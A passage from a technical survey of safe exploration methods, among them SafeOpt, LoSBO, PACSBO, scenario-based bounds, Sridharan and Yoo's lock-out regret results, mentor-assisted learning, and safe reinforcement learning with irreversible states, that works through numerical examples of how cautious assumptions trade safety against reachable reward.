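The growth rule subtracts ε, L times the distance and any tightening of the limit from the same margin. For a single step, raising L by 0.5 therefore has the same effect as requiring an extra 0.5 of margin everywhere. The table shows the results when the learner starts at setting 1.

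| Change from the original example | Reachable settings | Best reachable reward |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 to 4 | 4 |
| limit stricter by 0.5 | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| L = 1.5 | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| ε = 1 | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| limit stricter by 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L = 2 | 1 | 1 |

Setting 8 stays safe in every row, even under the stricter limits, so the best safe reward is always 8 and the whole difference in results is lock-out loss. An organization can publish a moderate safety limit and still get the results of a severe one if its engineers choose cautious values for L.

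Underestimating L is dangerous. If the user assumes L = 0.7, the learner can certify every setting up to 3 from setting 1. Setting 2 then appears to have enough margin for three steps, since 2.4 − 3 × 0.7 = 0.3, so the learner certifies setting 5, which is unsafe. Because setting 5 also has the highest reward, the learner is likely to keep choosing it unless a measurement reveals the mistake.

Some versions of SafeOpt don't use L. Sui and colleagues note that the learner can also certify a setting directly if the low end of that setting's confidence range is above the limit. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* also works directly from the Gaussian process and criticizes the usual approach for adding another critical parameter that the user has to set. In such methods, the kernel and β replace L, and they can also be set too cautiously or too boldly.

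### The number that SafeOpt's safety depends on

SafeOpt's confidence ranges are valid only if β is large enough, and choosing a valid β requires information that users rarely have. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem in detail.

Every kernel defines a family of functions, known as a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Each function has a norm, a number that reflects how large its values are and how sharply they vary. With the squared exponential kernel from above, for example, a function that changes by 1 within a tenth of a length scale has a norm of at least 10, even if it is nearly flat everywhere else.

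The user has to supply B, an upper bound on this norm. In the version of SafeOpt that Fiedler and colleagues recommend, β equals B plus a term for measurement noise. If B is 10, every range therefore extends at least 10 standard deviations in both directions.

The formula in the original SafeOpt paper gives far wider ranges. It includes a factor γ for how much information the trials can provide. Even if γ is only 1, ten trials and a failure probability of 1% give a β of more than 300, which makes the ranges too wide to be useful in practice. Fiedler and colleagues report that, as far as they know, all earlier implementations instead set β by a rule of thumb, such as 2, 3 or 4, which invalidates the safety guarantee.

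To see how much this matters, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and simulated 10,000 sets of noisy measurements for each. With β = 2, the true function left its confidence range at one or more inputs in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the rule of thumb failed very often for some functions and rarely for others, and a user cannot tell beforehand which kind of function a machine has.

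They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on one function whose norm was 10. With β = 2, it tried unsafe settings in 2,862 runs. With a norm bound of 2.5, which is too low, it did so in 1,338 runs, although the allowed failure probability was 1%. With the correct bound of 10, it never tried an unsafe setting.

Using the correct bound reduced final performance in a larger test of 100 functions, with 10,000 runs per function and 20 trials per run. Final performance is the reward above the safety threshold at the setting the learner believed best, as a share of what the true best setting would give. The last row is for LoSBO, an alternative that Fiedler and colleagues propose.

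| Version | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0 | 0 | 90.90% |

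With the correct norm, almost a third of the runs never started exploring, and with twice that norm, more than two thirds never did. The risk of a violation also varied widely between functions. With β = 2, about 4% of all runs had a violation, but nearly 29% of the runs on the worst function did.

The reported figures probably understate how much caution can reduce performance, because Fiedler and colleagues deliberately placed each seed in the same safe stretch as the best setting, with no unsafe region between them. In the nine-setting example, this would be like starting at setting 7 instead of setting 1. Even a learner that never moves can do fairly well from such a start.

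### Does too high a norm cause a delay or a permanent loss?

Not all of the runs that never started represent lock-out loss. When L is fixed separately, a high norm bound widens the confidence ranges, but repeated measurements of the same setting narrow them again. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the learner is at setting 1 of the example, with a margin of 2 and L = 1. To certify a neighbour, it must narrow the range until the low end is only about 1 below its estimate. This takes roughly β² measurements, which is 4 for β = 2, 100 for β = 10 and 400 for β = 20. A learner with only 20 trials can't certify a neighbour in the last two cases, but one with enough trials eventually would.

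Other versions of SafeOpt also use the norm bound B in place of L. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, subtract B times a distance that the kernel defines. Doubling B doubles the margin each step requires, as doubling L does, and no number of measurements compensates for this. Overestimating B therefore causes a learning loss in one version of the algorithm and a lock-out loss in another.

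### Why users can't simply look up the norm

Mathematicians have many formulas for the norm, but Fiedler and colleagues found none that gives a usable upper bound. Some formulas require exact values of the unknown function. Others can be computed from a limited number of points but give only lower bounds, which are no use for safety. Engineers may know how fast a motor responds or how much force a joint can take, but nobody has a general way to turn such facts into a norm.

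The user can't find the value by trial and error either, because every trial has to be safe from the start. Choosing a very high value as a precaution leads to the stalled runs in the table. It is also unclear what counts as very high, since the norm has no direct physical meaning.

In another test, Fiedler and colleagues gave SafeOpt the correct norm but a kernel length scale four times too long, which implies a function that varies much more slowly than the real one. SafeOpt then violated the safety limit. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs but only 943 violations in 10,000 runs for the worst function. These figures can't both be right, because an average can't be higher than the worst case. Using the wrong type of kernel with the right length scale made little difference to performance.

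They conclude that SafeOpt, as people use it, produces cautious behaviour but doesn't enforce a hard limit. That may be acceptable when a failure means repeating an experiment, but not when it means injuring a patient.

### Relying on the Lipschitz constant alone

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, removes the norm from the safety check. The user has to know a Lipschitz constant L and a bound E on the measurement error. After measuring a value y at setting x, the learner certifies every setting x′ for which y − E − L·distance(x, x′) is at least zero. These settings are safe because the true margin at x is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

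If both assumptions hold, this guarantee is certain, not just highly probable. The learner uses the Gaussian process only to help choose where to measure next, so a bad β can make the search less efficient but not unsafe. This is why LoSBO could use the optimistic β = 2 in the tests without any violations.

The test conditions were favourable, however. Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10%, and they knew the exact limit on the noise. Real users know neither the true function nor the exact noise limit. There is also no theorem about what LoSBO will eventually find. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it could fail to explore properly in unusual cases, although they didn't see this happen.

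Setting E too high can also prevent the learner from opening new settings, because LoSBO checks single readings instead of averages. In the nine-setting example, suppose measurement errors never exceed 0.5 but the user assumes they could reach 2. The highest possible reading at setting 1 is 2.5, but opening a neighbouring setting requires a reading of 3, so the learner stays at setting 1 however often it measures.

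Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, object that users usually don't know L or the noise limit either, and that L is hard to estimate. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest getting L from the physics of the machine or from a detailed simulation, and leave engineers to judge each case. Estimating L from trials on the real machine would be circular, since those trials would already have to be safe.

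The assumption about L is still easier to discuss than one about a norm, because an engineer can ask whether a 1% change in a controller setting could plausibly double the overshoot.

The choice of statistical model affects where the search stops. CoLSafe, another method that relies on L, estimates each setting's value by averaging measurements within a fixed distance of it, which takes much less computation than a Gaussian process. Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues present it in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025). As with SafeOpt, a theorem guarantees that CoLSafe finds nearly the best setting in its reachable safe set.

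That set is smaller, though, because averaging over neighbours introduces an error of up to L times the averaging distance, and more data at the same distance doesn't remove it. In a simulation with a robot arm, L was 1.75 and the averaging distance 0.5, so the growth rule in the theorem subtracts more than 1.75 from every margin before it accounts for any step. CoLSafe's certified safe set stopped growing after about 60 trials, while SafeOpt's later grew larger. But SafeOpt needed about an hour of computation for its last trial and CoLSafe only 12.3 seconds, so limited computing power can also cause a lock-out loss. The user can choose a shorter averaging distance to get closer to the true safe optimum, but the search then takes more trials.

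### Estimating the norm from data

PACSBO keeps the norm but tries to estimate it during the search. The norm of the Gaussian process's current best guess tends to be too low, because the best guess is smooth wherever the learner has no data. PACSBO therefore generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far, averages their norms and adds a statistical allowance. The estimate is valid if the true function's norm is no higher than the average norm of infinitely many such random functions. Tokmak and colleagues proved a guarantee for the norm estimate but not yet for the safety of the whole search.

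The 2025 method of Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues adds that safety proof. It generates 1,000 random functions that fit the data, ranks them by norm, and uses a value near the top of the ranking as its bound. With the paper's settings, it can discard nearly 80 of the highest norms. With more data, the random functions become more alike and the bound usually gets tighter.

In a test on 200 functions, the bound was too low in two cases. On a function with a true norm of 5, SafeOpt failed to find the best setting within the allotted trials when given a norm bound of 25, and it tried unsafe settings when given a bound of 1. The new method found the best setting without violating the safety constraint.

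Its guarantee is weaker than this result suggests. The paper's settings allow a 10% chance that the norm bound is wrong and a 1% chance that the confidence ranges fail for other reasons. The guaranteed probability that the whole search is safe is therefore about 89%, and even that figure holds with only 99% confidence.

The proof also assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the process that produces functions in nature, so this assumption amounts to a prior belief about the machine. The user now has to trust a way of generating functions instead of guessing a number.

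The method also estimates separate norms for small regions around the settings it has tried. This helps because functions are often roughest where they are unsafe. Consider a system that multiplies its distance from a target by a factor a at every step. It slowly approaches the target if a = 0.9999 but moves away faster and faster if a = 1.0001. This tiny change in a produces a huge change in the outcome, which makes the norm of the whole function large. A learner that uses a single norm everywhere has to be extremely cautious among harmless settings because the function changes sharply in a region it will never go near. Local norms avoid some of this lock-out loss, provided that the assumption about random functions holds in each region.

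### Replacing smoothness with simulated functions

The most recent approach needs neither the norm nor the Lipschitz constant. In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) ask the user for a computer model that can generate random functions like the unknown one. The learner adjusts each generated function to fit the measurements so far. At every setting, its confidence range runs from the lowest to the highest value among these functions, and it certifies the setting if the lowest value is above the limit.

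A statistical theory called the scenario approach gives the number of functions needed to build the band. If the true function is one more random draw from the same source, it is unlikely to leave a band that already contains many draws. In an example with 1,000 settings, the standard version of the theory required 21,338 functions to make a band that contains the true function with 90% probability. Only 41 of them touched the edge of the band and so determined its shape. A refined version adjusts the sample size based on the number of these edge functions, and it needed a final sample of 674. The resulting band was also tighter over most of the range, which allows the learner to certify more settings.

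This approach can handle functions with sudden jumps, which have no finite Lipschitz constant, but only if the user builds the possibility of jumps into the model. If the model generates only smooth functions and the real machine has a sudden drop, the band may miss it.

The safety theorem also covers less than SafeOpt's, because it applies to each trial separately. With the paper's settings, each new trial is safe with at least 90% probability. The failure probabilities can add up over a run, so after ten trials the theorem allows for a violation in every run. The authors tuned a real pendulum in 20 trials without a violation, which is encouraging but comes from a single machine. They leave the effect of a wrong model to future work.

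A related method, presented in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025), uses simulated noise to set confidence ranges for sensors that occasionally give extreme readings or are noisier at some settings than at others. The user needs a realistic model of the noise and still has to know the norm.

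## When a safe learner can never reach the better option

SafeOpt's permitted set can stop growing long before it includes the best safe setting, and a better algorithm can't always fix this. Sridharan and Yoo prove that in some problems, every learner that takes only provably safe actions loses at least a fixed amount of reward per round, however long it runs.

### What might be safe and what must be safe

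In this model, the learner picks an action in each round and gets a noisy reading of that action's risk. It also finds out how well every other action would have done in that round. The learner doesn't know the true risk function, only a class of functions that contains it. The risk readings gradually rule out functions in that class.

The optimistic set contains every action that is safe in at least one of the remaining worlds. The pessimistic set contains every action that is safe in all of them, so it is the certified safe set. Suppose a clinic has three treatments and considers three worlds possible. The table shows each treatment's risk minus the limit, so zero or less is safe.

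| | Treatment A | Treatment B | Treatment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in world 1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Risk in world 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Risk in world 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Benefit | 1 | 5 | 8 |

At first the pessimistic set contains only A, while the optimistic set contains all three treatments. If world 1 is the true one, repeated use of A shows a risk of −2, which rules out world 3 and certifies B. The clinic can never certify C, because C is harmful in world 2, and A and B behave the same in worlds 1 and 2, so no number of patients on these treatments can tell the two worlds apart. The clinic therefore gives B forever and loses 3 per patient, although C is safe and the clinic knows that it would work better.

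Sridharan and Yoo's algorithm lets an ordinary learning method choose from the optimistic set, then replaces its choice with a certified action. The replacement may earn less reward, but trying it may also rule out some worlds. To compare these effects, Sridharan and Yoo take the reward lost through the replacement and subtract κ times the remaining disagreement about the replacement's risk, where κ sets how much reward a unit of information is worth. If the result never rises above zero, the learner gets enough information for all the reward it gives up. Because the amount it can learn is limited, its total loss then grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If the result stays above zero in the long run, the learner keeps giving up reward for too little information.

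### A safe set that perfect knowledge cannot enlarge

The clinic's set of A and B is an example of a general pattern. Sridharan and Yoo consider a set P of actions with these properties:

1. Every action in P is safe.
2. Even if the learner knew the exact risk of every action in P, each action outside P would still be unsafe in some world that fits this knowledge.
3. The best action in P is worse than the best safe action by at least c.

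They prove that, in this case, any learner that must guarantee safety in every round has regret of at least c·T after T rounds, measured against the best safe action. For the clinic, c is 3. In the nine-setting example from safe Bayesian optimization, settings 0 to 4 form such a set, with c = 4.

The proof starts by giving the learner all of P as its safe seed set. This can only help, since the learner can ignore the extra actions. The learner has to begin inside P, where its readings can at best reveal each action's exact risk. By the second property, for any action outside P, some world produces the same readings but makes that action unsafe. The learner can't distinguish this world from the true one, so it can't certify the action. It therefore stays inside P for the next round. The same argument applies to every later round, so the learner never leaves P and loses at least c each round.

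The proposition doesn't establish how common such sets are. Their Theorem 4.7 shows that such a set must exist whenever the learner keeps giving up reward for too little information, whatever rule it uses to replace uncertified actions. In that case, no safe learner can make its average loss per round fall to zero.

The theorem assumes that the rewards are fixed and known and that the situation doesn't change between rounds. It also assumes that the class of worlds has a finite "eluder dimension", which roughly limits how many actions in a row can each have a risk that can't be predicted from the risks of the earlier ones. The last assumption is that every unsafe action is exactly as good as the best safe action, which makes the constraint cost zero, so the whole lasting loss is lock-out loss. This assumption is artificial, but the c·T bound doesn't depend on it.

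Sridharan and Yoo prove the theorem by imagining a learner that plays a nearly optimal action as soon as it can certify one. Until then, it tries the certified action whose risk is most uncertain. Under the theorem's conditions, it never certifies a nearly optimal action, so it keeps measuring, and its uncertainty about every certified action shrinks towards zero. The set P of all actions it ever certifies contains only safe actions, none of them nearly optimal. If exact knowledge of their risks were enough to certify another action, that action would already be in P. P therefore has all three properties. The argument works only in the limit of endless measurement, so it doesn't show how soon P will stop growing.

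### When the only safe action teaches nothing

The smallest example is a learner that can turn one knob left or right, to any setting a between −1 and 1. The risk is f × a, where f is an unknown number between −1 and 1, and a setting is safe if its risk is zero or less. Unless f is zero, one direction is safe and the other is not, but the learner knows only that the centre, a = 0, is safe.

At the centre, the risk is zero whatever f is, so readings there are pure noise and give the learner no information about f, even after a million rounds. If a full turn to the left is safe and earns 1, the learner earns 1 less than it could in every round.

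Sridharan and Yoo use a version with d knobs to show that the usual requirements for learning are not enough. Linear functions are among the easiest to learn, and good algorithms exist for estimating the risk and choosing actions. But the learner has no safe action that would give those algorithms any data.

Slack alone doesn't solve this. Suppose the limit on risk is 0.1 instead of zero, and f can be any number. The centre's risk is now below the limit, but the centre still gives no information, and even a tiny turn would be unsafe if f were large enough.

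For a finite list of actions, Sridharan and Yoo assume that any two possible worlds differ by at least Δ in the risk of some action in the safe seed set. The learner can then keep trying informative safe actions until only one world is left. If two worlds differ by 0.1 on a safe action and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the learner needs about 1,100 readings to tell them apart with a 5% chance of error. If they differ by 0.01, it needs about 108,000. If they don't differ on any safe action, no number of readings is enough, and the learning loss becomes a lock-out loss.

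### How a small ball of safe actions ends the loss

Now suppose the learner has d knobs and knows that every combination within a distance b of the centre is safe, where b is also the limit on risk. The learner can infer that risk rises by at most 1 per unit of distance, because otherwise some combination within that distance would exceed the limit. It can also use these safe combinations to measure the effect of every knob.

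Like Hutchinson and colleagues' algorithm, the learner then scales a promising action back until it can certify the result.

With linear rewards, the regret is at most of order (d/b)·√T. The table shows this bound for two knobs, without constants and logarithmic factors.

| Radius b | Bound on regret over a million rounds | Rounds until the bound on average loss falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20,000 | 4 million |
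| 0.01 | 200,000 | 400 million |
| 0.001 | 2 million | 40 billion |

Losses in this model are at most 1 per round, so the bound in the last row exceeds the most a learner could lose in a million rounds. The average loss eventually disappears for any radius above zero, but never for a radius of zero. Still, a system that runs for only a million rounds may gain nothing from having a radius of 0.001 instead of zero. The bound is an upper limit, so the true loss may grow more slowly as b shrinks, although Pacchiano and colleagues' lower bound shows that very small slack can lead to large losses even for the best algorithm.

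### When only the average has to be safe

The permanent loss disappears if the learner is allowed to violate the limit as long as the average violation shrinks towards zero. Sridharan and Yoo's learner can then play its choice from the optimistic set without replacing it, and it has the same regret as the ordinary learning algorithm.

The violations stay small in total because the learner learns from them. Any action in the optimistic set is safe in at least one remaining world, so its true risk can exceed the limit by no more than the range of its risk across the remaining worlds. A large violation is possible only when that range is wide, in which case the reading is informative and narrows it. For linear constraints, the total violation grows only about as fast as √T. This argument limits each violation separately, without offsetting unsafe rounds against safe ones.

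For the single knob, suppose f is 0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. After about 16 full turns in the wrong direction, the learner can estimate f to within a quarter of a unit, which is enough to tell with reasonable confidence which direction is safe. The total violation from these turns is 8, or an average of 0.000008 per round over a million rounds. A learner that stays at the centre loses a million units of reward over the same rounds.

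### What would make the barred option available

A permanent lock-out loss can occur even when the better option is safe. The clinic can't give treatment C because its class includes world 2, which is not the real world. If the clinic had a sound reason to leave world 2 out of its class, it could give treatment C at once.

Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, show how much a safe learner's reach depends on the class of risk functions it assumes. Their method, SGP-UCB, has the same two phases as Safe-LUCB. If the risk is a polynomial of known degree and the seed is varied enough, its regret relative to the best setting that meets the limit by a small margin, wherever that setting lies, grows more slowly than T. A parabola, for example, has three unknown coefficients, so measurements at three safe settings determine the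 risk everywhere, even on the far side of an unsafe region, where SafeOpt could never go.

Learning may still take a long time. Suppose the three safe settings are 0, 1 and 2, and the learner fits a parabola to its measurements there to predict the risk at setting 8. Errors at the three settings combine into an error about 59 times as large in the prediction. With a noise level of 1, the learner needs about 14,000 measurements at each setting to predict the risk at 8 with a standard error of 0.5. If the true curve isn't a parabola, the prediction may be badly wrong however many measurements the learner takes.

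When Amani and colleagues assume only smoothness, their guarantee for SGP-UCB requires a much larger seed, the set of settings known to be safe at the start. In simulations with 100 settings and a large seed, SGP-UCB had lower regret than two SafeOpt-type methods because the safe sets those two methods could reach didn't include the best setting. With a small seed, SGP-UCB did poorly.

Whether a learner is locked out also depends on how certain it must be that an action is safe. Suppose a clinic has 100 untried treatments, knows that exactly one is harmful, and may run a 5% risk of ever causing harm. It can't certify any of them as safe, because any one could be the harmful one. But if it picks one at random and gives it to everyone, the chance of harm is only 1%, so the clinic escapes the lock-out while staying within its overall allowance. Sridharan and Yoo's proof rules this out by assuming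 that a safe learner must certify each action as safe before playing it. Their c·T bound therefore doesn't always apply to a learner that only has to keep its overall chance of a violation low. Randomness helps much less when there is a single untried treatment that might be harmful. The clinic could try it with a probability of at most 5%, and would remain locked out at least 95% of the time.

New sources of information can also end the loss. A laboratory test that gives different results in worlds 1 and 2 would settle whether C is safe without exposing a patient to it. A backup controller can let a robot collect data that would otherwise be too risky to collect. The c·T bound is permanent only for a learner that gets all its information from its own certified actions.

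### Learners that stop exploring without a safety rule

A learner can also settle on a worse option when no safety constraint applies. The economist Michael Rothschild analysed such a case in *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974). As *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (2015) summarizes the model, a firm that doesn't know its demand curve repeatedly charges a price and observes the demand. The firm loses money when its price is too high or too low, but what it observes helps it find the best price. Rothschild showed that a firm with a finite list of prices may never learn which is best, even if it follows the optimal policy.

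Suppose the current price earns 0.5 per day. A new price has a 20% chance of earning 0.9 and an 80% chance of earning 0.1, and one day's trial would show which. The trial costs an expected 0.24. If it succeeds, the seller gains 0.4 on every later day. A seller who values each day's earnings at 90% of the previous day's expects these gains to be worth 0.72, so the trial is worthwhile. At 70%, the expected gains are worth only about 0.19, so the seller keeps the old price forever. When sales are noisy, even a patient seller may see poor sales at the better price by chance and abandon it.

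*The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey, points out that such incomplete learning occurs only if future rewards count for less than present ones. F. P. Kelly proved in 1981 that the corresponding rule without discounting leads to complete learning. Giving future rewards equal weight doesn't help Sridharan and Yoo's learner, because it is not allowed to run the trial, whatever the potential gain. The seller also has no reason to regret its decision, given what it believed at the time, whereas the safe learner may know exactly how much reward it is missing.

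A system may stop exploring for reasons other than its safety constraint. If a longer time horizon or extra reward for trials would make it explore again, it stopped because exploring was expected to lose more reward than it gained.

### Asking a mentor

Someone who already knows what is safe can give the learner information that it couldn't safely collect. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a learner that faces a situation in each round and either chooses an action itself or asks a mentor and takes the mentor's action. Each action has some chance of causing a catastrophe. The learner never observes these chances, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

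The goal is for both the share of rounds in which the learner asks the mentor and the extra chance of a catastrophe over the whole run, compared with the mentor, to fall to zero as the run gets longer. The learner can also copy the mentor's action from a similar situation, which adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two situations.

Even so, the goal is impossible in general. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the range is split into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, but knowing which one doesn't help in any other section. The wrong action causes a catastrophe with a probability of at most 0.005%, and 0.0025% on average. If the learner asks the mentor 1,000 questions in a million rounds, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. About half of its guesses are wrong, so it takes the wrong action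 about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would avoid one with certainty.

Plaut and colleagues prove that for any learner, if the rate at which it asks its mentor questions falls to zero, its worst-case chance of a catastrophe approaches 100% as the run gets longer, even when the mentor is perfectly safe.

The learner can achieve the goal if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is simple enough to learn. For example, a doctor might operate whenever a measurement is above a fixed cutoff. The doctor's choices in all 10,000 sections then depend on that one cutoff, so a few answers reveal most of the others. The technical condition is a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations for which the class allows every possible combination of answers. For a single cutoff, it is 1. The situations also must not be too concentrated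 in a small region. A stricter condition on the class, a finite Littlestone dimension, removes this second requirement.

The learner keeps a weighted list of policies that the mentor might be following. It asks the mentor for help at random times and uses the answers to update the weights, which keep mistakes rare. It also asks before taking an action if the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended that action, which keeps each mistake small.

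The learner can still ask a very large number of questions. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bound on questions over a million rounds is 100,000 if one number describes each situation, and about 720,000 if it takes ten. The learner becomes self-sufficient in theory, but with ten numbers it may still ask in most rounds.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to learners that must also earn reward and whose actions can have irreversible effects. The corresponding bounds on the number of questions are about 32,000 and 530,000. They consider the algorithm unready for practical use, partly because it must measure perfectly how familiar a situation is, and detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is still an open problem.

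### Can the learner surpass its mentor?

Both papers define regret as the gap between the learner's performance and the mentor's, so their theorems guarantee only that the learner nearly matches the mentor. The algorithms also cannot search for something better, because they use no information about rewards and learn only which action the mentor would take.

The mentor's behavior determines how much lock-out loss this removes. In the earlier drug example, the learner couldn't get from the second dose, which helped 40% of patients, to the tolerable third dose, which helped 60%. If the mentor gives the third dose, the learner can reach nearly 60%. If the mentor has only given the second dose, the learner ends up at about 40%, and the lock-out loss remains.

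Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a stronger result under different assumptions. The learner observes rewards and can hand control to an advisor. In a related post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, the advisor only has to avoid catastrophic actions and have some chance of taking a nearly optimal one. Plaut and colleagues explain that the learner's long-run reward can then approach the optimum even if the advisor's does not.

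The learner can surpass the advisor because it learns from the advisor's rare good choices. Suppose a doctor never gives an intolerable dose but chooses the third dose for only 1% of patients and the second for the rest. The doctor's treatments help 40.2% of patients on average. Once the learner has seen the doctor give the third dose, it knows that this dose is tolerable, and it can learn from the results that the dose works better. It can then give everyone the third dose, and the share of patients it helps approaches 60%.

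Kosoy's theorem requires more knowledge about the world than Plaut and colleagues' result. It assumes finitely many possible environments, each with finitely many states, while theirs allows infinitely many situations. The advisor must also never act unsafely, since the learner treats everything the advisor does as safe. The guarantee doesn't apply if the advisor never takes a nearly optimal action.

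### Declining to act

Liaw and Plaut consider a learner without a mentor. In each round, it sees a situation and either abstains, which always earns zero, or follows an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can do unlimited harm. The learner knows that the policy works in one familiar situation and that the policy's reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations.

Abstaining, like leaving the knob at its centre, is safe but gives no information about what the policy would have done. Liaw and Plaut prove that this can make a lasting loss unavoidable. Suppose every situation in a run of T rounds lies at a distance T from the familiar one. The policy's reward might be 1 in all of them, or it might be 1 − L·T. In the good case, a learner that never acts loses 1 per round. In the bad case, a single action loses almost L·T, or about L per round when averaged over the run.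 No learner can guarantee a vanishing average loss in both cases.

They also prove that caution is necessary, because a learner that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough.

Their own algorithm acts only within a distance of ln T from the familiar situation, which is about 14 for a million rounds. It divides this region into small cells and follows the policy in each cell until the evidence shows that the policy does harm there. It would fail a constraint that must hold at every step, because it can do harm before the harm is detected, and the distance limit only caps how bad each mistake can be.

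If the situations come from a fixed probability distribution, the average loss of this algorithm falls to zero as the planned run gets longer, but it can fall very slowly. Suppose the share of situations beyond a distance r is 1/r. The learner then abstains in about 7% of rounds in a million-round run because the situation is too far from what it knows, and in about 4% in a trillion-round run. Within a single run, it never finds out whether the policy would have worked in those situations. The average improves only because a longer run leaves more time to make up for a bad mistake, so the learner can act further from what it knows.

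## Reinforcement learning: irreversible steps and strict limits

In a bandit problem, a learner that tries a poor but safe option can choose freely again in the next round. In reinforcement learning, each action also changes the situation, or state, in which the learner makes its next choice. A skier in a valley with no lift may be unharmed but unable to leave. A safe learner therefore has to check both that a state is harmless and that it can get out again.

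Researchers usually model reinforcement learning problems as Markov decision processes, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. Many exploration algorithms assume that the process is ergodic, meaning that the learner can get from any state to any other and so can undo every mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel point out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) that most physical systems aren't ergodic. For example, a helicopter can't take off again after it has crashed.

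### Safety as the ability to return

Moldovan and Abbeel define safety as the ability to return to a home state. A policy is 90% safe if the learner would still have at least a 90% probability of getting back when someone ends the experiment. This probability accounts for both chance events and the learner's uncertainty about the world.

The definition applies to whole policies because lists of safe states or actions don't work. In one of the paper's examples, two policies start with the same action in the same state, but one keeps an 80% chance of returning and the other is certain to end in a trap. The first action is therefore neither safe nor unsafe in itself. Knowing that a way back exists isn't enough either, because a learner that knows one of two paths leads home, but not which one, can't count on returning.

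The paper illustrates the effect of the safety level in a grid world. Each square has a height from 1 to 5, and all five heights are equally likely until the explorer sees the square. The explorer can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time. When it enters a square, it sees the heights of the surrounding squares.

On one map, the explorer would learn most by moving east. The way back crosses a square it hasn't seen yet, and one of that square's five possible heights would block the path. The move is safe, meaning the explorer can return, with a probability of 0.8. An explorer with a safety level of 100% never moves east, but one with a low enough safety level does.

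On another map, a move to the south-east also looks unsafe at first, because the explorer knows of no way back. After seeing more of the map, it works out that the move is safe. This explorer has only a learning loss, rather than the first explorer's lock-out loss, because it can get the missing information from squares it is already allowed to visit.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any policy meets a given safety level is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Their method instead uses a stricter test that is faster to compute but excludes some moves the safety rule would allow. The test replaces the possible worlds with a single average world and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. On the first map, it raises the estimated risk of getting stuck from 20% to 40%, so the explorer moves east only if the required safety level is about 60% or lower.

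The safety level also doesn't limit the risk of a whole mission, because the algorithm makes a new plan after every step and treats its current position as home. If an explorer makes ten independent moves that are each 80% safe, its chance of avoiding every trap is about 11%.

Safety limits can even help exploration. Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover on a map of a real area of Mars, where it could drive down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones. At a safety level of 100%, it couldn't explore at all. At 98%, it gained more than twice as much information about the terrain as an explorer with no safety limit, which soon got stuck in a crater. At 70%, it gained about eleven times as much. These are single runs on one map, but they show that a learner without a safety rule can also lose the ability to reach parts of its environment.

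### Certifying both arrival and return

Later methods combine the return requirement with the growing safe sets of SafeOpt. A recent example is CoLSafe-MDP, which Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) present in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*. The learner knows where each action leads but not how safe or rewarding each state is. It starts from a safe seed set and knows a Lipschitz constant for safety and reward. It adds a new state to its certified safe set only if the state passes three tests:

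1. The safety measured at a certified state is high enough to cover the distance to the new state.
2. The learner can reach the new state in one step from the certified safe set.
3. The learner can get back to that set using only states that pass the first test.

Suppose a rover stands at the top of a cliff. The ground below is flat, and a ramp leads back up. The rover can't add the ground below to its certified safe set until it has shown that every part of the ramp is safe. If it can't show this from the top, it never goes down, even if the ground below is safe.

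Murali and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learner never enters an unsafe state and eventually finds a nearly optimal policy. Their benchmark is the best policy restricted to safe states that the learner can reach, so the guarantee leaves out any lock-out loss. The guarantee can also be fairly loose, because the method has the same permanent averaging error as the earlier CoLSafe. With the settings from the paper's experiments and rewards between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward can be at most 100, and the theorem allows the learner to end up more than 16 below the best reachable policy.

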